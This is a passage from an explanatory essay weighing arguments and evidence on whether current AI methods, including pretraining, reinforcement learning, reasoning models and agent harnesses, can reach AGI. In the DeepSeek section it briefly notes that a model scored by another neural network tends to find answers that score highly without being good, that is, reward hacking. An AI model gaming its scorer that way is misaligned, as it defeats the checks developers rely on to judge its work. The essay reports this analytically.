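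Ordinary work doesn't come in such neat steps. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that METR's data on research and engineering tasks fitted a constant chance of failure for each minute the task would take a person. An agent that succeeds at half of one-hour tasks would then succeed at a quarter of two-hour tasks, the same exponential decline as in LeCun's argument but measured in minutes instead of tokens. Hamilton (2026) reanalysed the problem with a model in which the failure rate could change over time, and Ord withdrew his hypothesis. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord now says that agents probably become less likely to fail per minute as a task continues. This counts against a fixed rate of decay, though selection may explain part of it, since an agent that is still doing well after an hour probably has one of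 the easier tasks.

LeCun's formula is a fair, even generous, description of a model that answers without reasoning and never checks its work, but it sets no limit on systems that can notice and repair mistakes. Long tasks still require a very low rate of uncaught mistakes, and how low a developer can get that rate depends on how easy the work is to check.

### What a child has seen

LeCun also argues that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI, because a four-year-old has already taken in about as much data through the eyes as nearly all the public text on the internet contains. He has used the calculation behind this for years and repeated it in an interview that IT之家, a Chinese technology news site, reported in November 2026. A typical language model trains on about 20 trillion tokens, or 60 terabytes (TB) at 3 bytes each. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000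 hours, during which the optic nerve has carried about 2 megabytes a second, or 115 TB in all. LeCun rounds both figures to about 100 TB, allowing up to 30 trillion tokens for the text.

The two totals are about equal, which is odd for an argument about quantity. They would fit just as well with the claim that language models now get as much data as a child does. (In an early 2024 version, LeCun assumed that the child took in ten times as many bytes per second, which made the child's total 50 times the model's.) The argument depends mainly on another premise, that what the child sees contains something essential that text leaves out.

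The number of bytes is a poor guide to how much a system can learn from its input. Most of what reaches the eye is almost the same as what reached it a moment before, while text records what people thought worth writing down. LeCun replies that redundancy is useful because a system learns the structure of the world by predicting one part of its input from another. This is reasonable, but he thereby concedes that the number of bytes isn't what matters.

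Children born blind are harder for him to explain. They miss all 115 TB and still learn to speak, reason and find their way around, so the data in the calculation isn't necessary. They don't prove that text would be enough, because they still have touch, hearing and the ability to act on things and feel the result.

The conclusion also applies only to models trained on text alone, and developers now train many leading models on images, and often on sound and video, as well. Video is plentiful too. People upload about 500 hours of it to YouTube every minute, so 16,000 hours arrive in about half an hour. LeCun has made this comparison himself as a reason to train on video, but he doubts that a language model with images added will learn from them properly.

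His alternative is a learned world model, which predicts what will happen next in a given situation. In the design he favours, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), it works as follows:

1. One network turns what the camera sees into a compact description, a list of numbers that can leave out unpredictable detail such as the movement of individual leaves.
2. Another network takes this description and a possible action, and predicts the description of what would follow.
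3. To reach a goal, the system tries out many sequences of actions in the predictor and carries out the one whose predicted result is closest to the goal.

LeCun thinks that predicting video in full, the way a language model predicts every token, would waste most of the network's capacity on unpredictable detail.

LeCun left Meta to found a company, AMI Labs, on this idea. It has raised over $1 billion, according to Brown University (2026). The best-known demonstration of the approach is V-JEPA 2, a network that Assran and colleagues at Meta described in June 2025. They trained it on more than a million hours of internet video and then on less than 62 hours of recordings of robot arms. It could plan the movements of arms in two laboratories that it had no data from, and succeeded in 65% to 80% of attempts to pick up an unfamiliar object and put it somewhere else. That is impressive for so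 little robot data, but moving objects is far from general intelligence, and the system could do almost none of the things that people use language models for. It is also a neural network trained by prediction, so LeCun's programme falls under the broadest of the four meanings of "current technology", even though he regards language models as a dead end.

### An octopus, a board game and the streets of Manhattan

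The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that a model trained only on text cannot learn meaning, however much text it is given. They define meaning as the relation between linguistic form and what a speaker intends to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language. In their view, the training data contains only form, so one side of the relation is missing.

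They illustrate this with two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and connected by an underwater telegraph cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns the statistical patterns in the messages so well that it can cut the cable and answer A in B's place. The octopus handles small talk well, and when A describes a home-made coconut catapult, it can reply with suitable praise. Then a bear attacks A, who has only a few sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus doesn't know what bears or sticks are, so it can't help.

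The argument has held up poorly as a prediction about behaviour. A current chatbot will give sensible suggestions for fending off a bear with sticks, because people have written at length about bears, sticks and weapons, whereas the octopus had only two people's messages. Bender and Koller can still maintain that the chatbot doesn't mean anything by its advice, but that claim doesn't limit what the chatbot can do, which is what most definitions of AGI are about. Their argument also applies only to systems trained on form alone, and an agent that trains by writing code, running it and checking whether the tests pass has some access to what the code refers to.

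Their argument leaves open whether a network can work out the hidden state of a world from sequences of symbols alone, which experiments can address. Kenneth Li and colleagues tested this in *Emergent World Representations* (2022) with Othello, a board game in which players place discs and turn over their opponent's. They trained a small GPT-type network on 20 million randomly generated games, each written as a list of moves, and gave it neither the board nor the rules. After training, about 0.01% of the moves it proposed were illegal.

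The network might have managed that with a large collection of shallow patterns. To check, the researchers trained a second, small network, called a probe, to read the state of each square from the first network's internal activity. The probe was wrong about 1.7% of the time, compared with 26% when it read a network with random weights. The researchers then changed the internal activity so that the probe would read one disc as the other colour. The network's choice of moves changed to fit the altered board, even when no legal game could have produced that board. So the network had built a representation of the board and was using it to choose moves.

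This is good evidence against the general claim that a system trained only on form can't learn about the world behind it. But Othello is a very favourable case. The board has only 64 squares, which 20 million games cover thoroughly, and the list of moves completely determines the state of the board. No collection of text determines the state of the world in this way.

Keyon Vafa and colleagues showed in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) how misleading good predictions can be. They trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. The networks proposed a legal next turn almost every time, which on the usual test would suggest that they had learned the map. Vafa and colleagues applied two stricter tests:

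- If two routes end at the same junction, the network should allow the same continuations after both.
- If two routes end at different junctions, the network should recognise a continuation that is possible from one and not the other.

The networks did badly. When the researchers reconstructed the street map implied by the proposed turns, it included streets that don't exist, some of them running over others. These errors made detours hard to handle. When the researchers closed 1% of the streets, one network's success rate fell from nearly 100% to about 67%. On the same tests, an Othello network trained on random games did well, but one trained on championship games did not, probably because good players reach only a small part of the possible positions.

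A 2025 study by Vafa and colleagues, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, repeated the exercise with physics. A network trained on simulated planetary orbits accurately predicted where the planets would be. The researchers then trained it further to predict the forces acting on the planets, and looked for the formula that best summarised its answers. The result was a nonsensical law of gravity, which differed for each sample of solar systems.

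These networks were small and trained on one kind of data, so the results don't carry over directly to a large model that has also read physics textbooks. People, too, often get around a city without an accurate map in their heads. But the experiments do undermine an inference that the case for scale depends on, from accurate prediction to a grasp of the underlying rules. The Othello network trained on random games had learned the rules and the taxi networks had not, yet they predicted the next move about equally well. The difference became clear only when a street was closed, as Chollet's definition would lead one to expect.

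### Proofs of impossibility

Iris van Rooij and colleagues claim to have settled the matter mathematically. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), they argue that no practical amount of computation could produce human-like AI by learning from data:

1. Imagine an engineer with ideal conditions, who can draw as many error-free examples of human behaviour as she likes and use any learning method.
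2. Her task is to find a program of limited size that behaves as a person might, noticeably more often than random choice would.
3. If some method could always do this in a time that grew no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, it could also be used to solve efficiently a whole class of problems that mathematicians strongly believe have no efficient solution.
4. So, unless that belief is wrong, no such method exists.

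They conclude that any system built in the near future will be at most a decoy that resembles human thought in some respects.

Michael Guerzhoy replied in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024) that the proof depends on an unjustified assumption about the data. Because of the word "always" in the third step, the proof rules out only a method that succeeds for every possible pattern of situations and behaviour, including patterns with no structure that a learner could exploit. Human behaviour is one particular pattern with a great deal of structure. Guerzhoy adds that a valid proof would have to define "human-like" precisely and account for the bias of real learning systems towards some kinds of solution.

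A worst-case proof of intractability may have little bearing on practice. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved in 1988 that training even a three-unit network to fit its data perfectly is computationally intractable in the same worst-case sense. Engineers can now train networks with hundreds of billions of weights because their data are not the worst case and they don't need a perfect fit. Van Rooij and colleagues can fairly respond that nobody has proved that human behaviour is an easy case. But that leaves the feasibility of AGI an open question, as it was before their proof.

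Other proofs concern hallucination, in which a model presents false statements as fact. In *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024), Ziwei Xu and colleagues use a method that goes back to Georg Cantor. They number all possible language models in one list and all possible questions in another. They then define the correct answers so that the answer to question 1 differs from model 1's answer, the answer to question 2 differs from the answers of models 1 and 2, and so on. Every model is therefore wrong about every question from its own number onwards, and so about infinitely many questions.

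The proof is valid, but it applies to any computer program that answers questions, including one that consults a database or checks its own work. It also applies to people if the human brain is a kind of computer. The correct answers are chosen so that the models get them wrong, so the theorem does not show how often a model will be wrong about questions that users would want to ask.

Adam Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, come closer to practice in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). They consider arbitrary facts such as birthdays, which a model can't infer from patterns in other cases. They show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining can be expected to get at least about 20% of them wrong. This assumes that the model's probabilities are well calibrated, as pretraining tends to make them. More text would help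 with people it mentions often enough, but there will always be some it mentions only once.

Kalai and colleagues nevertheless deny that hallucination is inevitable, because a model can output "I don't know." They blame its persistence partly on the way developers test models. Most benchmarks give no marks for "I don't know" and take none off for a wrong answer, so a model scores higher by guessing than by abstaining. Kalai and colleagues propose penalties for confident errors. A model developed with such penalties would still be unable to give many people's birthdays, but humans can't either, and no common definition of AGI requires it.

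## 2024 and 2025: slower gains from pretraining and the turn to reasoning models

The scaling laws implied that pretraining would keep improving models as long as developers could supply more computation and more text. By the end of 2024, text looked harder to supply than computation, and the leading companies had started putting their extra computation into reinforcement learning and longer answers.

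### One internet

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, gave the best-known statement of the problem in a conference talk in December 2024. According to the transcript in *Pre-training Is Dead*, he said that pretraining as people knew it would "unquestionably end", because computing power keeps growing but "we have but one internet". He called data the fossil fuel of AI. Computing's *Genuinely intelligent AI will be unpredictable, warns former OpenAI chief scientist* reported that he expected agents and synthetic data, meaning text that models generate, to come next.

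Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) project in *Will we run out of data?* that, if trends continue, developers will be training models on roughly the whole stock of public human text between 2026 and 2032, or slightly earlier if they train small models on extra text. The revised paper puts the stock at about 300 trillion tokens, 15 times the 20 trillion in LeCun's figure for a typical model. If parameters and text grow in proportion, as Hoffmann and colleagues advised, that is enough text for about 225 times the computation, probably a larger increase than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Developers can also train on the same text several times, generate new text, or find ways to learn more from each token. The data limit was therefore a reason to expect trouble within a few years, but it doesn't explain why people were already disappointed in early 2025.

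The disappointment was mostly about GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025 as its largest model so far. It was a conventional model without long reasoning, and OpenAI charged 30 times as much for input as it did with GPT-4o. OpenAI reported that GPT-4.5 scored 36.7% on AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o. That was a big improvement, but o3-mini, a much cheaper reasoning model, scored 87.3%. About six weeks after the release, OpenAI announced that it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from its service for programmers.

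GPT-4.5 did far better than o3-mini on short factual questions, so the extra pretraining had helped, mainly by adding knowledge. GPT-4.5 also did not contradict the scaling laws, which predict only a small fall in the loss even for ten times the computation. But developers now had a cheaper way to improve scores in mathematics and programming.

Overall progress didn't slow down. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into a single Capabilities Index. Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reported that the best score rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. Reasoning models are the obvious explanation, though OpenAI didn't show its first one until September 2024, about five months after the speed-up began. The index also can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of better pretraining. The faster rise is still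 evidence against the idea, which many people inferred from GPT-4.5, that AI as a whole had stalled.

### Training on answers that a program can check

OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, got 74% on AIME with a single attempt per question, where GPT-4o got 12%. OpenAI said it had used reinforcement learning but gave few details. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a method that worked about as well, in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Researchers call this kind of training reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, because a program can verify whether each answer is right.

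DeepSeek started with an ordinary pretrained model and trained a version called R1-Zero as follows:

1. Take 32 questions with known answers, such as competition problems in mathematics or programming.
2. Have the model write 16 answers to each, with its reasoning first. Because the model picks each token partly at random, the answers differ.
3. Score each answer with a simple program, which compares the final number with the correct one or runs the code on test cases. A second score rewards the model for putting its reasoning and its answer in the right places.
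4. Compare each answer with the others to the same question, using the formula below.
5. Adjust the weights so that every token in an above-average answer becomes slightly more likely, and every token in a below-average answer slightly less likely. Two limits keep the model from changing too much at once.
6. Repeat with new questions. DeepSeek did this 10,400 times.

The formula in the fourth step is

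advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the question is 17 × 24, and the model writes four answers instead of 16. (The example leaves out the score for format.)

| Answer | Score | Score − mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gets 398, checks it, finds the slip and corrects it to 408 | 1 | +0.75 | +1.73 |
| 398 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 418 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 308 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

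The mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Training makes the first answer more likely, including the part where the model checks its work. Nobody had to tell the model that checking is useful or write an example of it. But the method doesn't identify which part of an answer made it correct, so an answer that is correct by luck despite bad reasoning gets the same reward as a careful one.

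If all four answers are right, or all four are wrong, every score equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. A model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts has only a 15% chance of solving it at least once in 16 tries. So the method works best on problems the model sometimes solves, and the model learns nothing from those it never solves.

During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it wrote "wait" more often before going back over a step. The answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek therefore first trained the model on a few thousand readable examples, then added training stages for writing and general questions.

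For mathematics and code, DeepSeek avoided scoring answers with another neural network, because the model being trained tends to find answers that score highly but aren't good. The method is therefore hard to extend to work such as writing or management, where no simple program can check whether the result is good.

### What longer reasoning buys

A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token. If it has to give the product of two large numbers immediately, it must do the whole calculation in one pass through the network. If it writes down the partial products first, it can do a small part of the calculation in each pass and read the earlier results back from its own text. It can also check the result, or try another method when one fails.

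A developer can raise accuracy further by sampling several answers and taking the most common one. With 16 answers per question, this raised R1-Zero's AIME score from 77.9% to 86.7%.

These gains become expensive. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports tests of an early version of o3, OpenAI's successor to o1, on Chollet's coloured-grid puzzles. In the cheaper setting, o3 made six attempts per puzzle and scored 75.7%. In the other, it made 1,024 attempts per puzzle, used about 172 times as much computation and scored 87.5%, a gain of about five percentage points for each tenfold increase in computation. Each attempt was about 56,000 tokens long in both settings, so the extra money bought more attempts rather than longer ones.

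Longer reasoning can also be wasteful. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes a grid puzzle on which Google's Gemini 3 Pro used 96 tokens of reasoning and its Deep Think version used 138,000. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* notes that accuracy typically levels off as a model gets more time to reason.

### Two tests that language models were supposed to fail

The o3 result was a shock because scaling up language models had barely raised scores on ARC-AGI-1, the original version of Chollet's test. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) estimate in *ARC-AGI-2* that developers had scaled up base language models more than ten thousandfold in between. GPT-4.5 later scored about 10%.

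| System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 2024 | 5% | | |
| o3 preview, 6 attempts, December 2024 | 75.7% | | $26 |
| o3 preview, 1,024 attempts, December 2024 | 87.5% | | $4,560 |
| o3 as released, medium setting, spring 2025 | 53% | 3% | $2.52 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, late 2025 | | 31% | $0.81 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with a harness by the company Poetiq, late 2025 | | 54% | $31 |
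| Best models by July 2026 | | over 90% | |

The costs in the first two o3 rows are for ARC-AGI-1, and those in the later rows are for ARC-AGI-2. The preview's costs are rough. OpenAI never sold that model, so ARC Prize based its estimate on the prices of other models and changed it more than once. The paper *ARC-AGI-2* lists the preview's two settings at $200 and $20,000 per puzzle, while ARC Prize could pay a person about $5 to solve one.

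OpenAI had also trained the preview on 75% of the public training puzzles. This was legitimate, since those puzzles are meant for training and the test puzzles follow different rules, but it makes the preview harder to compare with GPT-4o. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model with less computation available, and OpenAI hadn't trained it directly on the puzzles. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reported that it scored 41% on the low setting and 53% on medium.

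By then ARC Prize had a harder test, ARC-AGI-2. Aggregating entries to a 2020 contest had shown that simple brute-force search could solve about half of one set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. ARC-AGI-2 uses the same kind of grids but combines several rules in one puzzle, or makes each step depend on the result of the last. In one puzzle the solver has to crop the picture to a frame, resize the coloured shapes and fit each into its matching hole. Each puzzle in the test sets was solved by at least two members of the public, and typical individuals succeeded in about 75% of their attempts. The released version of o3 scored 3%, and Chollet and colleagues don't treat scores below 5% as meaningful.

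Fourteen months later, the best models scored above 90%. So the claim that language models can't solve such puzzles is false, if "language model" includes models that are trained with reinforcement learning and reason at length. The claim holds up much better for pretraining alone, where an enormous increase in scale had improved scores very little.

Chollet himself drew roughly this distinction in December 2024. In his view, an ordinary language model stores a huge number of small programs and fetches the one that fits the prompt, so it can't do a task that needs a new program. He thought o3 had fixed this fundamental limitation because it could put together a new program for each puzzle, in the form of a chain of reasoning. He concluded that "architecture is everything" and that progress would come from new ideas rather than scale. But he was guessing that o3 worked by searching through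 many chains of reasoning while another model evaluated them. A month later, R1 got results similar to o1's with an ordinary network that generated one chain at a time. If that counts as a new architecture, it is still consistent with the sufficiency claim, under which reinforcement learning and long reasoning are current methods.

It is less clear how much the high scores reflect intelligence in Chollet's sense. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning correctly matched numbers to the puzzles' colours, with 3 as green and 6 as magenta, although the prompt contained only numbers and didn't mention ARC. Gemini had evidently seen a lot of ARC material in training. Chollet and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that models were now overfitting to both tests, perhaps accidentally, but that they couldn't tell how much this helped. They also accepted that reasoning models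 have some real ability to adapt to new tasks within domains the models know well.

Another reason for caution is CompressARC, a network with only 76,000 parameters and no pretraining. For each puzzle, it starts from random weights and trains for about 20 minutes on that puzzle's examples alone. It solves 20% of an ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set. GPT-4o got 5%, though probably on harder puzzles, yet nobody would call CompressARC more general. Both the early failures of language models on these puzzles and their later success are therefore weaker evidence about their generality than they seem.

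### Does reinforcement learning teach anything new?

If reinforcement learning only makes a model better at finding answers that it could already produce, then pretraining still sets the limit. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* using pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of the model's k attempts is correct. Pass@1 measures how reliable a model is, and pass@k for a large k measures which problems it can solve at all.

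An invented case with two problems shows how the two can come apart:

| | Problem A, per attempt | Problem B, per attempt | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 20% | 2% | 11% | nearly 100% |
| After reinforcement learning | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters scored about nine percentage points higher than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

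Some correct answers could be lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest questions. Of the 25 hardest school arithmetic problems that the base model answered correctly, 24 had at least one sound solution. For AIME the figure was five out of six, leaving out an unclear case. This is some evidence against lucky guessing, but the AIME sample is very small.

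Later papers objected to both the measure and the training. Xumeng Wen and colleagues (2025) counted an attempt as a success only if its answer was correct and another model judged its reasoning correct too. By that measure, the trained model stayed ahead of its base model on recent AIME problems even with many attempts. In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia reported training a small model for over 2,000 steps on a wide mix of problems. The trained model solved some logic puzzles that its base model failed however many attempts they allowed.

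*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) helps explain why the results differ. It used artificial problems so that the researchers could control what the model saw in pretraining. Reinforcement learning expanded what the model could solve within 128 attempts only when pretraining had left room for improvement and the training problems were just beyond what the model could reliably do. This fits the arithmetic of the group-relative method, in which a model learns nothing from problems that are too easy or too hard. A curriculum that moves from easier to harder problems is the natural remedy, and *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that it can extend a model's abilities beyond those of its base model.

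Yue and colleagues' result is probably a fair description of short training runs on small open models, but it isn't a general limit on reinforcement learning. They suggested that more training and many-turn interaction with an environment might change it. The idea that the base model already "contains" the answer is also vague, because, as they point out, a program that picks tokens at random will eventually produce a correct proof given enough attempts. Someone who can't check a model's answers can't use one that is right 2% of the time, so raising that to 90% is a large gain in ability by most definitions of AGI.

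The pessimistic view is still partly right. A model has to produce a correct answer before training can reinforce it, so reinforcement learning builds on what pretraining provided. It is unclear how far it can improve models in fields where nobody can write a program to check answers.

### Collapse on the Tower of Hanoi

In June 2025 Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple argued in *The Illusion of Thinking* that reasoning models fail completely once a problem becomes complicated enough. They used four puzzles whose difficulty they could raise gradually, including the Tower of Hanoi and a river-crossing puzzle. Ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better on the easiest versions, reasoning models did better on the medium ones, and both scored zero on the hardest. Just before the puzzles became too hard for them, the reasoning models began to write less reasoning instead of more,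 although they were well below their output limit. Putting the solution method in the prompt didn't help much.

Alex Lawsen replied within days, in a short paper that he later said had started partly as a joke, although its main objections were serious:

- A Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks takes 32,767 moves. At about ten tokens per move, writing them out takes some 330,000 tokens, and the models had a limit of 64,000. Some of them wrote that they were cutting the list short.
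- The river-crossing puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs of people with a boat that holds three. Apple had included such cases and scored them as failures.
- When Lawsen asked models for a program that would print the 15-disk solution, they wrote a correct one.

The second objection is right. The first is right about the largest puzzles, but the models were already failing by ten disks on the Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,023 moves, or about 10,000 tokens. Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues reran the tests in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) and settled much of the dispute. When they used only solvable river crossings, the models easily solved puzzles with more than 100 pairs. On the Tower of Hanoi, the models still had trouble at around eight disks, even when they were allowed to give the solution a few moves at a time.

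One of the failures Apple reported was partly an error in the test, and the other was real. The real one is less surprising than the paper's title suggests, because Apple counted a single wrong move as failure, and even a small chance of error per move can make a mistake likely over 1,023 moves, as in LeCun's formula. Most people would also make a mistake in a thousand moves without a physical puzzle, and a sensible person would write a program, as Lawsen's models did. The drop in reasoning effort is harder to explain away, since a system that judged difficulty well should have reasoned longer on the harder puzzles.

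### The price of further gains

Toby Ord argues in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) that reinforcement learning works but needs too much computation to scale very far. He uses charts that OpenAI published for o1. Giving the model 100 times as much computation while answering raised its AIME score from about 20% to about 80%, but giving it 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised the score only from about 33% to 66%. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning would have to increase 10,000-fold to match the effect of the 100-fold increase in computation while answering, and a millionfold to match one step between GPT generations.

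His explanation is that reinforcement learning provides very little information per attempt. In pretraining, the model gets a correction at every token. When a program scores an answer right or wrong, the model may write 10,000 tokens and get at most one bit of information.

The early gains took little extra computation because reinforcement learning was a tiny part of training. If it takes 1% of the computation, increasing it tenfold adds only 9% to the total. If it takes half, as xAI claimed for Grok 4 in July 2025, a tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord concludes that much of the later progress has to come from longer reasoning, which makes each use of the model more expensive.

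Ord's numbers are only a rough guide because they depend on one company's charts of one model on one exam. He also holds the method fixed as the scale changes, while in practice methods improve. On ARC-AGI-2, the released o3 scored 3% at $2.52 per puzzle in April 2025, and by the end of the year Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% at $0.81. Some of that improvement may come from familiarity with the puzzles, but costs have fallen in other areas too. His argument is a good reason to doubt that the rapid gains of 2024 and 2025 can continue through larger-scale reinforcement learning alone. It is weaker evidence about how far current methods can go while researchers keep making them more efficient.

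### What AI researchers thought in March 2025

People who think that current methods won't be enough often cite a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025). About two-thirds of the 475 respondents were academics, and a fifth were students. The association reports that 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed in yielding AGI.

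The press often described the survey question more narrowly than it was worded. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* presented it as a question about scaling up large language models. The survey's wording is broader but vaguer because it doesn't specify a method, so each respondent had to decide whether it included reasoning models. Respondents could have had these models in mind, since o1 had been available for months and the association's report cites DeepSeek-R1 in its chapter on reasoning. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, the panel behind the report still saw fundamental weaknesses in long-term planning, continual learning and memory despite the recent progress of reasoning models.

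The 76% also may not be a share of all 475 people, because respondents chose which topics to answer. Only slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning. Of those, 61.8% thought that symbolic techniques, which use explicit rules and logic, would have to make up at least half of a system with human-level reasoning. Anyone who believes that would expect scaling neural networks to fall short, whatever the networks had recently achieved. It is less clear how they would judge an agent that writes and runs a program, since the program is symbolic and a neural network wrote it.

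The survey is good evidence that doubts about scaling were common among researchers, not just among a few well-known critics. It is somewhat dated as a forecast, because the respondents answered before reasoning models had solved most of ARC-AGI-2. Progress on one test might not have changed their minds, though, particularly if their doubts were about memory and continual learning, which neither version of the test measures.

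## 2022 to 2026: how a language model is made into an agent

The relabelling reading depends on the technical claim that an agent is the same language model as a chatbot, with some software around it. This was true in 2022 but is less accurate now, because developers train models to work inside that software. The software, called a harness, can also make a large difference to performance. In one test from September 2026, changing the harness raised the same model's best score from 62.7% to 99.9%.

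### Reason, act, observe

Most agents still use some version of the loop that Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) described in *ReAct*, short for reasoning and acting. They used Google's PaLM, left its weights unchanged, and put a few worked examples in the prompt. The loop works as in the online-shop example, except that the model writes a few sentences of reasoning about what to do next before it calls a tool. Yao and colleagues call the result of a tool call an observation.

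In Yao and colleagues' notation, the context at step t is

c_t = (o_1, a_1, …, o_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, o_t)

where each o is an observation and each a is an action. The model chooses its next action on the basis of c_t. Earlier agents could choose only from a set A of actions that do something outside the model. ReAct enlarged the set to A ∪ L, where L is all possible text. Writing a piece of reasoning changes nothing outside the model and returns no observation, but it stays in the context, so the model can use it when it chooses the next action.

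For questions about facts, the model had three tools. One returned the first five sentences of a Wikipedia article, one found the next sentence containing a given phrase, and one submitted the answer. The table condenses an example that the researchers wrote for the prompt. It concerns the Colorado orogeny, an episode of mountain building. The task is to find the elevation of the area that the eastern part of the orogeny extends into.

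| Reasoning | Tool call | Observation |
|---|---|---|
| Find the area first, then its elevation | Search "Colorado orogeny" | Mountain building in Colorado and nearby |
| This doesn't mention the eastern sector | Look up "eastern sector" | It extends into the High Plains |
| Find the elevation of the High Plains | Search "High Plains" | The name can mean either of two regions |
| The American region is the right one | Search "High Plains (United States)" | They rise from about 1,800 to 7,000 feet |
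| That answers the question | Finish with "1,800 to 7,000 ft" | |

The search for "High Plains" was too vague, but the model could use the result to make it more specific. A model without tools would have had to produce the whole chain of facts from its weights.

The loop didn't always improve accuracy. On HotpotQA, where each question requires at least two Wikipedia articles, PaLM got 27.4% right with ReAct and 29.4% when it reasoned without tools. On a test of checking factual claims, ReAct led by 60.9% to 56.3%. ReAct changed the kinds of error more than the total number. Among the HotpotQA failures that Yao and colleagues read, invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of those without tools and none of those with ReAct. But 47% of ReAct's failures were reasoning errors, and in a frequent one the model kept repeating the same thought and action.

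Acting also let the model do things that a text-only system can't. In WebShop, a simulated shop with 1.18 million real products, ReAct bought an item that met every requirement 40.0% of the time. The success rate was 30.1% when the same model acted without writing any reasoning, and 59.6% for expert humans.

*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes that the written reasoning was responsible for such gains. It attributes the model's success in a household text game, which Yao and colleagues had also used, mainly to how closely the examples in the prompt resembled the task. Trivial changes to the examples, such as using synonyms, could affect the results. This is a serious objection to ReAct as a prompting method, but it matters less for recent models, which can run the loop without worked examples.

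### AutoGPT and BabyAGI

In spring 2023, two small open-source projects ran GPT-4 in a loop to pursue open-ended goals. AutoGPT, by the developer Toran Bruce Richards, prompted GPT-4 for the next step towards the user's goal, carried it out with tools such as web search, and repeated the process. BabyAGI, by the investor Yohei Nakajima, kept a to-do list. Separate prompts had the model do the top task, add new tasks based on the result, and reorder the list.

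Both projects attracted enormous attention, but neither could reliably finish substantial work, for three main reasons:

- **Loops.** The model repeated searches it had already made, as in Yao and colleagues' experiments, or added tasks to the list faster than it completed them.
- **Lost context.** The standard version of GPT-4 could take in about 8,000 tokens, which a few web pages would fill. The programs could put older results in a searchable store, but then they had to retrieve the right one at the right moment.
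- **No recovery.** OpenAI had trained GPT-4 mainly to answer people. When a step failed, the model often carried on as if it had worked, or tried the same thing again.

In November 2023, Grégoire Mialon and colleagues published GAIA, a test of 466 questions that are conceptually simple for people but require browsing the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. People answered 92% of the questions correctly, and GPT-4 with hand-picked plugins answered 15%. AutoGPT, running on GPT-4, got less than 1% of the medium-difficulty questions right, which was worse than GPT-4 did without tools.

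By autumn 2025, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored about 75% on GAIA's public questions. The answers are public too, so some of the improvement could come from their presence in training data. Leaked answers probably don't explain most of it, because agents have also become much better at other work with tools.

### Training for the loop

Yao and colleagues had already found that training could make a model much better at the loop. They collected 3,000 successful ReAct runs and trained smaller versions of PaLM to imitate them. The trained version with 8 billion parameters did better on HotpotQA than the version with 62 billion did with any prompting method they tried.

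After 2024, developers applied reinforcement learning to whole sequences of actions. For example, the model might get a copy of a software project and a bug to fix. It reads and edits files and runs programs, perhaps over dozens of steps, and a set of tests at the end determines its score. Training makes the reasoning and tool calls from successful attempts more likely. If an attempt succeeds because the model noticed a failed command and tried something else, that behaviour becomes more likely too. OpenAI said in May 2025 that it had trained the model behind its coding agent, Codex, with reinforcement learning on real programming tasks.

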